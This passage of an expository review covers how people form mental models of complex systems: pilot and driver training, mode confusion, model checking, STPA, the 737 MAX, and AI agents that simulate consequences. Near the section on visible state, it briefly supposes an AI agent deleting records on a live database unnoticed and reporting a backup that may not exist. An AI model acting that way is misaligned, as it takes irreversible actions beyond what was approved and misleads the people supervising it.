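Driver training comes closest to showing an effect on real accidents. An American course called Risk Awareness and Perception Training shows new drivers scenes in which something could hide a hazard, such as a lorry parked just before a pedestrian crossing, and has them mark where they should look. Anuj Pradhan and colleagues tracked young drivers' eyes on real roads and found that those who had taken the course looked at the critical places 64% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had not. The course also helped in situations it had not shown.

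The evidence is mixed on whether looking in the right place prevents crashes. Thomas and colleagues tested a version of the course in California on more than 5,000 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test. Over the next year, the trained drivers as a whole did not have significantly fewer crashes than the untrained drivers. Trained men had about 24% fewer crashes than untrained men. Trained women had slightly more than untrained women, though the difference among women could easily be due to chance.

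A result that appears in only half the sample deserves caution, because splitting data in several ways will sometimes produce an effect in one part by chance. This result is a little more believable because failing the hazard perception test in New South Wales also predicted crashes among men but not among women. Perhaps young men have more of the crashes that looking ahead can prevent.

Simulators let people practise for emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in reality, but people may respond less well when they don't know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly practised, including a stall. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies were presented in the usual way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised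 the responses many times, but had rarely had to work out which emergency they were facing.

A small experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues suggests that varied practice could help. Twenty pilots practised handling problems with an aircraft's controls in a simulator. Half met the problems in a predictable order, and half in varied and unpredictable scenarios. The second group did better in a later surprise test. Someone has to devise the scenarios, but varied practice otherwise needs few more resources than repeating the same drill, so it seems worth adopting even on this evidence.

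### Learning by making mistakes

In error-management training, learners get only basic instructions and explore a system for themselves, and the trainer tells them that mistakes help them learn. More conventional training leads learners through the correct steps so that they make as few mistakes as possible. In 2008 the psychologists Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 experiments, with 2,183 people, that compared error-management training with other methods. On average, people who received error-management training performed 0.44 standard deviations better, a moderate difference.

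The benefit depended heavily on how closely the test tasks resembled those in the training. On similar tasks it was 0.20 of a standard deviation, so the average person trained this way would outperform about 58% of those trained by another method. On tasks with a different structure it was 0.80, which raises the figure to about 79%. This is unusual, since training normally helps most with the tasks it covers. A likely reason is that making mistakes teaches people how the system fails and how to recover, which they would not see by following correct steps.

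Many of these experiments taught people to use computer software, where a mistake wastes a few seconds. The method can't be used on a live reactor, and a simulator is a good substitute only if it fails in the way the plant would. The experiments also measured how well people performed a task, not whether they could predict a failure and stop before causing it. Learners who get used to recovering from mistakes might become bolder, which would be harmful where recovery is impossible. A trainer could guard against this by including some steps that end the exercise immediately.

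### Correcting the model directly

A trainer can try to show people their mental models and correct them, rather than rely on practice to improve them. Lin, Bai and Hao (2014), in *Effectiveness of Mental Model-Based Training for Complex System Operators*, tried this at a data centre in China that handles online payments. Its operators look after five connected subsystems. When something breaks, all five may show symptoms at once, and the operators have to work out the cause together.

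Each operator judged which pairs of ten fault symptoms were related. A computer drew the answers as a network, with a line joining each related pair. In a two-hour session, operators studied their own networks, compared them with their teammates' and with one based on experts' answers, and tried to agree on a better version. The researchers scored each operator's model by how closely it correlated with the experts'.

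Twenty-three operators took the training and 23 did not. About six weeks later, the trained operators said they reflected on their work and learned from colleagues more often, but their mental models were no closer to the experts' than those of the untrained group.

Neither result is strong evidence of whether the training worked. The second test used a different set of symptoms, and the average correlation with the experts fell from 0.37 to 0.05 in the trained group and from 0.39 to 0.04 in the other. Both groups are unlikely to have forgotten almost everything in a few weeks, so the second test was probably too hard or a poor fit with the experts' answers, and could not have detected an improvement. The operators' reports of their own behaviour have another weakness, because the researchers did not choose at random whom to train. They trained those who were about to spend a month on rotating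 shifts in teams of five, while the others worked normal hours. People on shift in a small team may consult their colleagues more even without training.

### Planning every move of a puzzle

Raymond Arnold, who designs planning and reasoning exercises, bases one on the computer game *Baba Is You*, in which players push words around to change the rules of each level. Players normally learn by experimenting, but in Arnold's exercise they must write down a complete plan for the level before their first move, with a probability for each step, and aim to get it right the first time. The probabilities help players notice that a plan made of many likely steps may still be unlikely to work.

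Arnold described sessions with three junior researchers in AI safety. After studying a difficult level, each of them decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. They gave the assumption a probability of about 70% and went ahead. The plan failed, and they found another assumption, which also seemed about 70% likely. Each of them did this three times, and all nine predictions were wrong. One person did lower a single estimate to 60%. If the estimates had been sound and independent, the chance of nine failures would have been

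0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000.

Several readers defended part of the reasoning. A puzzle always has a solution, so if a level can be solved only when an assumption holds, the assumption must be true. The players' mistake was believing they had ruled out everything else. One experienced player put the success rate of such last-resort guesses at under 10%. Outside a game, there may also be no solution. Operators may have no safe way to restart a damaged plant tonight, however carefully they look for one, so believing that a plan "has to work" is not evidence that it will.

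A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person solved a level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chance of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were. There were too few people to show that experience made the difference. Arnold has not tested whether repeating the exercise makes people better at it, let alone at planning in general. For now, it is a vivid demonstration of overconfidence in a setting where people can simply try again after a plan fails.

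Arnold's own experience gives reason to doubt how far such practice carries over. He became well calibrated on a quiz-like training game within a couple of hours, but this helped little when he began making predictions about things he cared about. In early research on training people to avoid biased reasoning, the training likewise helped reliably in the subject it covered, but it often failed with new problems unless it was extensive or people knew they were taking a test.

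A more recent experiment had more encouraging results. Graduate business students played a computer game that teaches people, among other things, to look for evidence against their own theories. Some played it before a class exercise and others played it afterwards. The exercise, modelled on the decision to launch Challenger, asked whether to enter a car in a race despite a history of engine failures. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the risky option, even though nobody had told them the game and the exercise were connected or reminded them of the training, and the problem looked nothing like the game. But the case materials contained everything the students needed to recognise the danger, whereas the operators at Chernobyl lacked some of the information they needed.

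## Designing machines whose failures people can foresee

Designers can change a machine to fit the mental models people are likely to have, instead of relying only on training to change those models. A Chernobyl operator would not have needed to know about the tips of the control rods if the shutdown button had always reduced the power. Much of the research on this kind of design comes from airliner cockpits, where pilots have shared control with computers for decades.

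### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Many automatic systems have modes, which are settings that change how the system behaves and what its controls do. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode the system is in, and so about what it will do next. A harmless example is typing a password without realizing caps lock is on. Aircraft modes are harder to track because the autopilot changes some of them by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude.

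In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, quite well but did much worse with unusual events.

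Before take-off, each of the 20 pilots had to describe how to abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to take-off power and pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought of it as standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

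The pilots were only describing an abort, and some might have coped in a real one. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would do this in practice, because pilots who do not understand the autothrottle have no reason to expect the throttles to move.

Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off run. Seven pilots knew of no way to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might have to do at once to avoid another aircraft. When the radio signal that guides the final descent failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The main sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared, and people easily overlook it when something is missing.

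The percentages are now only of historical interest, since they come from 20 volunteers and one type of cockpit. But the experienced pilots did clearly better than the others on only three of the tasks, which suggests that they had learned little about the aircraft's rarer behaviour from flying it. Some pilots could also state a fact about the system but did not use it when they needed it in flight.

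*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why experience may teach operators so little. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued that automating a process can add to its human operator's problems. The operator must still take over when the automation fails, and Bainbridge points out that this requires the manual skill to steady the process and the mental skill to work out what is wrong. Both skills depend on practice, and operators get much less of it once the process is automated.

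Suppose a plant has 50 upsets a year and operators used to handle them all. New controls now handle 49 of them, so the operators get only one chance a year to practise, on the upset that was too difficult for the controls. Before they can respond, they also have to work out what the controls have already done.

### Searching for surprises by computer

In a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews, one captain was told to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. He set the altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the function that stops the climb at the chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarmed altitude capture because the new mode would now stop the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain set a faster climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode but left altitude capture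 disarmed, so the autopilot was no longer set to stop at 5,000 feet.

As an aircraft climbed past its altitude limit in a simulated flight, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where there might have been another aircraft on a real flight. Altitude capture had armed but then disarmed, and the only sign of the change was that a label had disappeared from a small display window.

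John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used this case to show how designers could find such surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. The method in Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, has five steps:

1. Write the operator's likely mental model as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and of the events that lead from one to another.
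2. Write the real system as another state machine.
3. Define what it means for the two to agree.
4. Have a program run both machines together through every possible order of events, until it finds a disagreement or has nothing left to try.
5. Change the machine, the display or the training to remove the disagreement, and search again.

For the autopilot, the pilot's model needs only one fact: whether the aircraft will stop at the set altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. The real autopilot needs two facts: which of four modes it is in, and whether altitude capture is armed. The machines agree if the pilot expects a stop exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is levelling off. The program found this sequence:

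| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Steady climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Steady climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a steady climb | Steady climb | No | No | Yes |

This is the captain's mistake, which the program found in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer. The program checks whether every state and action in the description meets the condition given earlier for a safe simplification. The second and third rows look the same in the pilot's model, but selecting a steady climb has different results in each, so the captain could not have avoided the surprise by thinking harder with that model.

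Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had already found the problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby tried this, the program found a new surprise. A pilot who pressed "hold altitude" on the way up would now disarm capture without knowing it. Rushby undid that part of the change, and the program found another surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling-off to cancel the stop, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the program found no more surprises.

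He also tried adding a light that is on whenever capture is armed. He modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random between "armed" and "not armed". With the repaired autopilot, a pilot who checked the light before every action was never wrong about the result of that action.

The program tries every possible sequence, while a test pilot in a simulator can try only a few. But somebody must guess the operator's mental model, and if the guess is wrong, the search may miss surprises that real operators will have. Rushby accepts that pilots' models differ and that nobody can look them up, but argues in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (2001) that a plausible general model is usually enough, because most reported surprises come from designs so bad that no simple model could predict their behavior.

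Designers can base a first guess at operators' mental model on the training manual, then simplify it as experience seems to. Denis Javaux proposed that operators forget rules they rarely need and merge rules that look alike. Rushby suggests checking the design against the simplified model as well, and changing the design until it passes. Designers could also check a new aircraft against the model that pilots bring from an older one. In principle, that might have caught the Kegworth captain's belief that the right engine supplied the cabin air.

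Rushby and his colleagues applied the method to autopilots on the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, and in each case it reproduced surprises that pilots had already reported. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so these results do not show how many unknown surprises the method would find. The method also leaves out tiredness, distraction and time pressure. Later work combined the search with simulations of pilots and aircraft, as in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013).

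The program checks every possible order of events, but only of the events that somebody wrote into the description. If the description doesn't include "sensor fails", the program will never check what happens when a sensor fails.

### Treating a wrong model as a cause

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and their causes. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, explains that every controller, human or machine, bases its actions on a process model, which covers the current state of the controlled process, the state it should be in and the ways it can change. A computer's process model consists of variables and program code, while a person's is a mental model. Either can be wrong even when no part has broken. For example, a spacecraft's software may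 shut off the engines during descent because its process model wrongly shows that the spacecraft has landed.

Analysts first decide which accidents they want to prevent, then diagram the controllers and the commands and information that pass between them. They consider four ways each command could be unsafe and look for causes. Thomas uses a train's automatic doors as an example. The table shows the four ways for those doors, along with possible false beliefs.

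| How the command is unsafe | Example | False belief that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | Doors stay shut during a fire | There is no emergency |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | Doors open between stations | The train is at a platform |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | Doors open just before the train stops | The train has already stopped |
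| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Doors keep closing on a passenger | The doorway is clear |

The analysis can also expose decisions that nobody has made. Suppose the controller tracks three yes-or-no facts: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The designers then have 2³ = 8 situations in which to consider opening the doors. One is a fire in a train that has stopped in a tunnel. Opening the doors could let passengers fall onto the track, and keeping them shut could trap passengers in the fire. The designers need to choose between these dangers in advance.

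Thomas argues that fault trees and FMEA overlook many such cases because they are designed to find parts that fail, whereas software does exactly what it was programmed to do. This is a good reason to expect STPA to find different hazards, but Thomas was writing to develop the method, and the argument does not show how many more hazards STPA finds.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. They had 13 in common, for a total of 30 different hazards. That total is slightly imprecise because two of the STPA hazards each matched two from the FMEA.

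The capture-recapture formula used earlier for comparing two lists gives an estimated total of

21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36,

so about six hazards were probably on neither list, and such estimates tend to be too low. FMEA found about as many hazards involving software as STPA did, although Thomas's argument would predict fewer. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for failures of communication between parts.

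Neither method found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this was because the system needs little from the driver. But a driver with a wrong mental model may trust the system to brake for something that its radar and camera cannot detect, which is an obvious danger. STPA gives analysts a place to record such a danger, but they still have to think of it. One person applied each method, so differences between the analysts could also explain differences between the lists.

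### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

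In STPA's terms, MCAS had a wrong process model, which represented the aircraft as close to a stall. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, but assumed that pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they had trained for in which the tail keeps moving by itself, and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

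The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail's movement, but not to the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to deal with several apparent problems at once, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that they had one cause.

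The tail's movement also did not look much like the runaway the pilots had trained for. MCAS moved the tail for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots pressed a switch to correct it, and started again five seconds later. Pulling back on the control column interrupted a runaway on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Indonesian crew had no mental model of it.

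Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about the danger, and that crew switched off the motor too. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

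Boeing had to guess the pilots' mental model, as designers using Rushby's method also must. Its guess left out most of what the pilots would see and hear. Boeing could have tested the guess by simulating the sensor failure, with all the resulting warnings, for ordinary airline pilots who, like those in Casner's experiment, did not know what was coming. It later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and push the nose down only once for each event, and changed the training so that pilots practise the failure in a simulator.

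### Predicting what an AI system will do

Nobody can describe a large language model as a state machine with seven states, so people who use one have to judge from its past answers where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. As a result, the more capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially where mistakes had serious consequences.

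A better model can give people a higher share of wrong answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. A weak model fails so obviously at the hard ones that people use it only for the easy ones, and it gets 49 of those right. A stronger model gets 90 of the 100 right. After seeing it solve some hard questions, people assume it can do the easy ones too, as a person could, and they give it all 100. The share of wrong answers they receive rises from 2% to 10%.

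The comparison between particular models is now history, because developers have replaced them several times. The way people generalise has probably changed less.

People can predict some complex systems well, however. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that this requires three conditions:

- The idea behind the algorithm is *available*, meaning that it comes readily to mind.
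- It is *compact*, so that a person can think of it as one idea.
- It is *aligned*, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. (This is not the alignment of an AI system's aims.)

They tested this with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from the social network X. Each participant saw posts that one algorithm had ranked, without any explanation, and practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher. After each practice answer, participants learned whether they were right. They then made more predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

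| Example of a ranking rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Quality of writing, as scored by a large language model | None |
| Number of first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "we" | Available |
| Quality of writing for some posts and its reverse for others, depending on how many likes they have | Compact |
| Number of likes, with random errors added | Aligned |

People predicted an algorithm correctly 85% of the time on average when it met all three conditions, and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all the conditions and at most 61.6% for every one that did not. People could predict the language model's scores without knowing anything about how it worked, but hardly anyone thought of counting pronouns, even though that calculation is trivial.

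The result is partly true by definition, because a person who has the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does must predict correctly. But the conditions could have helped separately, and the experiment found no clear sign that they did. Most people who failed had never found the right idea. People whose description fully matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time.

Some people predicted well with a wrong model. One participant simply put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, reposts and views. In these posts, the shorter one usually happened to score higher on the formula. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, such a model works until conditions change, and the person gets no warning before it fails.

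Other participants responded to their mistakes by adding factors to their explanations without saying how the factors combined. One thought that the ranking had something to do with views, reposts, dates and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. An explanation this vague is hard to disprove and predicts very little.

This was one short experiment with one kind of algorithm, and people compared posts from near the top and bottom of the ranking, which made the task easier. Popowski and colleagues also say that predicting an algorithm's errors is a different task, which often requires knowing how the algorithm works inside. Someone who knows that a filter removes abusive posts can predict most of what it does, but that knowledge doesn't help them predict which posts it will wrongly remove or leave up.

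### Errors that people can plan around

To foresee an AI system's failures, people need to know its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A boundary is easier to learn if people can describe it briefly and if the system errs consistently on one side of it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect people who work with these systems.

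A calculation shows how much the pattern could be worth. Suppose that an AI system inspects photographs of pipes for cracks and is right 90% of the time, while an inspector working alone is right 80% of the time. If the system's errors are scattered at random, the inspector cannot tell which answers to reject. The best policy is to accept them all, and the two together are right 90% of the time. Now suppose that the system is always wrong about photographs taken at night, which make up 10% of the total, and always right about the others. An inspector who knows this can judge the night photographs personally, and together they are right

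0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98%

of the time. A system with scattered errors would have to be 98% accurate to do as well. Before an irreversible step, such as putting a pipe back under pressure, a regular boundary has the further advantage that the inspector knows in advance when to stop and look.

An update can undo this benefit. Suppose a new version makes no errors on night photographs but misjudges some day photographs, amounting to 7% of the total. The system's accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%. But an inspector who hasn't heard about the change will keep judging the night photographs without the system's help and trusting it on the rest. Together they will be right only 91% of the time, with 83% coming from the system's correct answers on day photographs and 8% from the inspector's on night photographs. Developers who want people to foresee a system's errors therefore need to test how each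 update changes where errors occur, as well as how many there are, and tell the people who rely on the system.

### Fewer modes and a visible state

Pilots have good reasons for using different modes, so the cockpit studies do not imply that designers should simply remove them. In one of Sarter and Woods's low-altitude tasks, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a simple mode that they could set quickly. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, where they had more time, 11 of the 14 preferred to program the flight computer. Removing either option would have made one of these tasks harder.

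Rushby's example shows one way to keep the options. His repaired autopilot still had four modes, but the pilot could predict whether it would stop at the set altitude by keeping track of one yes-or-no fact. Designers can reduce the number of modes people have to keep track of without necessarily removing any from the machine. Rushby suggests measuring the size of the simplest accurate mental model. If even that model has too many states for a person to remember, the system is probably too complicated to operate safely.

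A machine can show people what they cannot remember, provided that its display shows the right thing. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve was stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but a lamp led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. Thomas points out that the lamp worked exactly as its designers intended. It showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

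People who supervise AI agents can make both kinds of mistake. Someone may approve a command that deletes records, thinking the agent is working on a test copy when it has switched to the live database. A label next to the approval button showing which database the agent is connected to would help prevent this mode confusion. An agent's message that it has made a backup is like the lamp at Three Mile Island, because it may show only that the agent gave the command. Before anyone approves the deletion, the software should open the backup and check that the records are there.

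## AI agents that simulate consequences before they act

An AI agent that could predict what a command would do could catch a destructive one before a person had to review it. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of web agents that sometimes buy the same non-refundable flight ticket repeatedly. People avoid this mistake because they can foresee losing the money.

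Chae and colleagues gave an agent a world model, a program that predicts the state that will follow an action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Craik in arguing that agents most need such predictions before taking irreversible actions.

### The basic loop

The agent repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions.
2. The world model predicts the next state for each one.
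3. A scoring model estimates how far each predicted state would advance the user's goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, then starts again from the page that really appears.

Suppose that an agent has pressed "Buy" and the page has frozen. The predictions might look like this, with invented scores.

| Proposed action | Predicted next page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Press "Buy" again | A second ticket and a second charge | 0.1 |
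| Return to the search page | The list of flights, with no news of the purchase | 0.3 |
| Open "My bookings" | A list that shows whether the purchase went through | 0.8 |

An agent without a world model has to choose from the first column alone.

Chae and colleagues first tested whether the language models of 2024 could make such predictions unaided. They gave four models a web page, the correct action and two possible next pages, one real and one that used similar words. The models picked the real page 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, the models had to find the correct action among ten. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% when also given the page that each action would lead to. Accurate predictions therefore helped it choose actions, although the first test suggested that it could not produce them itself.

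The researchers then trained a small language model as a world model, using about 14,000 recorded steps. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so they trained it to describe only the changes, such as a new price. With this model, GPT-4o's success rate on 812 web tasks rose from 12.8% to 16.6%. These rates are now out of date, but many later agents use the same loop.

Another agent of the time carried out actions and backed out of the bad ones, rather than simulating them first. It completed more tasks than the simulating agent, at 19.2%, but took about five times as long per task (748 seconds against 140). It also could not back out of irreversible actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, for which a prediction would be most useful.

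The researchers examined 50 of the world model's faulty predictions. Of these, 42% included something that should not have been there, such as a product the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how the website worked, and 24% were true but too vague to be useful. For example, a prediction that "the user will see various order options" would not warn anyone about a second charge.

The experiments counted completed tasks, so they don't show whether the world model prevented irreversible mistakes. The scoring model had learned to estimate progress towards the goal, and buying a ticket looks like progress. Unless the score includes the cost of a duplicate ticket, an agent could correctly predict the second charge and still make the purchase.

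### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The proof shows that researchers can recover an agent's predictions from its choices, without looking inside it. Suppose an agent will test a valve 100 times and can aim for it to open either at least 30 times or fewer than 30 times. If the agent reliably pursues the likelier goal, its choice shows whether it treats the valve as opening more or less than about 30% of the time. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows the estimate.

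Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered estimate is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent that handles 101 sub-goals with a failure rate of 10%, and an event that happens half the time, this gives

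√(0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.075,

so the estimate must lie between about 42% and 58%. For an event with a probability of 1%, the greatest possible error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. The same agent could therefore treat a 1-in-100 disaster as impossible. To guarantee an error of no more than half a percentage point, it would have to handle about 880 sub-goals in a row. Richens and colleagues point out themselves that an imperfect agent need not learn rare events.

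The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which excludes irreversible mistakes. Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could lead an agent to learn a world model, because it would have to solve tasks without repeated attempts. That is plausible, but the theorem does not directly cover death, because an agent cannot return from it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment and that its choices contain no randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where these assumptions do not hold. However, an agent that aims only at the immediate next state needs no world model. The theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information needed for prediction, not that the agent uses it to plan.

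### Agents that could simulate but gained little

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use perfect predictions. Each agent had an exact copy of its environment, where it could try an action at any point and observe the result before deciding what to do in the real environment.

The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, finding the way to a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In the lake task, one wrong step ends the game, and in Sokoban, a box pushed against a wall may be stuck for good. A perfect simulator should be especially useful in these two tasks.

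The table shows how often each of the nine models used the copy at least once, and its average success rate with and without access to the copy.

| Model | Tasks in which it simulated | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
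| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six models did worse with the copy, and two did very slightly better. Some hardly used it on certain tasks. For example, the largest Qwen model simulated in only 0.3% of the navigation tasks. Five models also had average simulation rates under 1% on separate questions about pictures, but the simulator there was an imperfect video generator, so ignoring it may have been sensible.

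GPT-5 was the most encouraging case. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in the lake game and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, although it simulated in only 20% of the lake games and 14% of the Sokoban games. The reported percentages are consistent with 64 games of each kind, so the gain in the lake game was about eight games and could be partly luck. Qian and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini models because of the cost.

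They found that agents were weak at deciding when to simulate, reading the results and using them. Agents often made a new plan after each simulated result without getting closer to the goal. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, although task difficulty probably explains part of this. When agents had to simulate before acting, success fell even further, which is stronger evidence that simulation itself could do harm.

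On the picture questions, agents often used the simulator to confirm an answer they had already chosen. The simulator could produce a convincing picture even when that answer was wrong. The Kegworth pilots' test of the right engine had the same weakness. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possible answers and comparing each with what the agent can observe.

Chae's agent had benefited from a much worse simulator than the one Qian's agents used. Ordinary software ran each action Chae's agent proposed through the world model, and a separate model scored the results. Qian's agents had to manage the simulation and evaluation themselves, with real and simulated results accumulating in one record. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison, but it seems safer to build these steps into the software around an agent than to leave them to the agent's discretion.

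According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the problems that Qian and colleagues identified are the main ones still to be solved. Later work has begun to address them. *WM-R1* (2026) trained graphical-interface agents to decide when to simulate. Early in training, they simulated about four times per task, often for actions with obvious results. By the end, they simulated about 1.8 times per task, mainly when the result was uncertain or a mistake would ruin all the later steps, and they earned higher rewards.

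*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) uses a simpler filter that gives the agent a prediction only if the world model's confidence in it is above a threshold. This keeps out bad predictions, but it could also keep out an uncertain warning of disaster, even when that warning might be reason enough to stop and check.

Simulating more options can make an agent overestimate how well its plan will work. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had agents play the board game Diplomacy and used language models to predict the results of their moves. Plans did worse in the game than predicted. When an agent did not know what the other players would do, giving it more moves to choose from increased the predicted benefit of the best move but not its actual benefit.

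A likely reason is that the plan that looks best is often the one the world model overrates most. Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of success and predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. On average, the best-looking of two plans will appear to have a 56% chance, the best of ten 65% and the best of a hundred 75%, though all of them still have a 50% chance. A long search before an irreversible step may therefore pick the plan whose dangers the world model underestimates most.

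### Plans that run but fail silently

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes immediate failures, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge, from latent failures, which give no sign that anything is wrong. In one latent failure, a kitchen robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then chops salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, so the salad is unsafe even though every action worked.

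A simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects tracks contamination and other hidden changes. Six language models each wrote plans for 100 recipes, with about 27 actions per recipe on average. The best model produced a plan without any failure for only 17 recipes.

The researchers then tried a prompt they call counterfactual foresight. Before each action, the model had to predict how the action would change the kitchen, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. The table shows how many plans out of 100 had at least one failure of each kind.

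| Model | Latent, ordinary prompt | Latent, with foresight | Irreversible, ordinary prompt | Irreversible, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 17 | 24 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 24 | 20 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 20 | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 35 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 37 | 34 | 37 |

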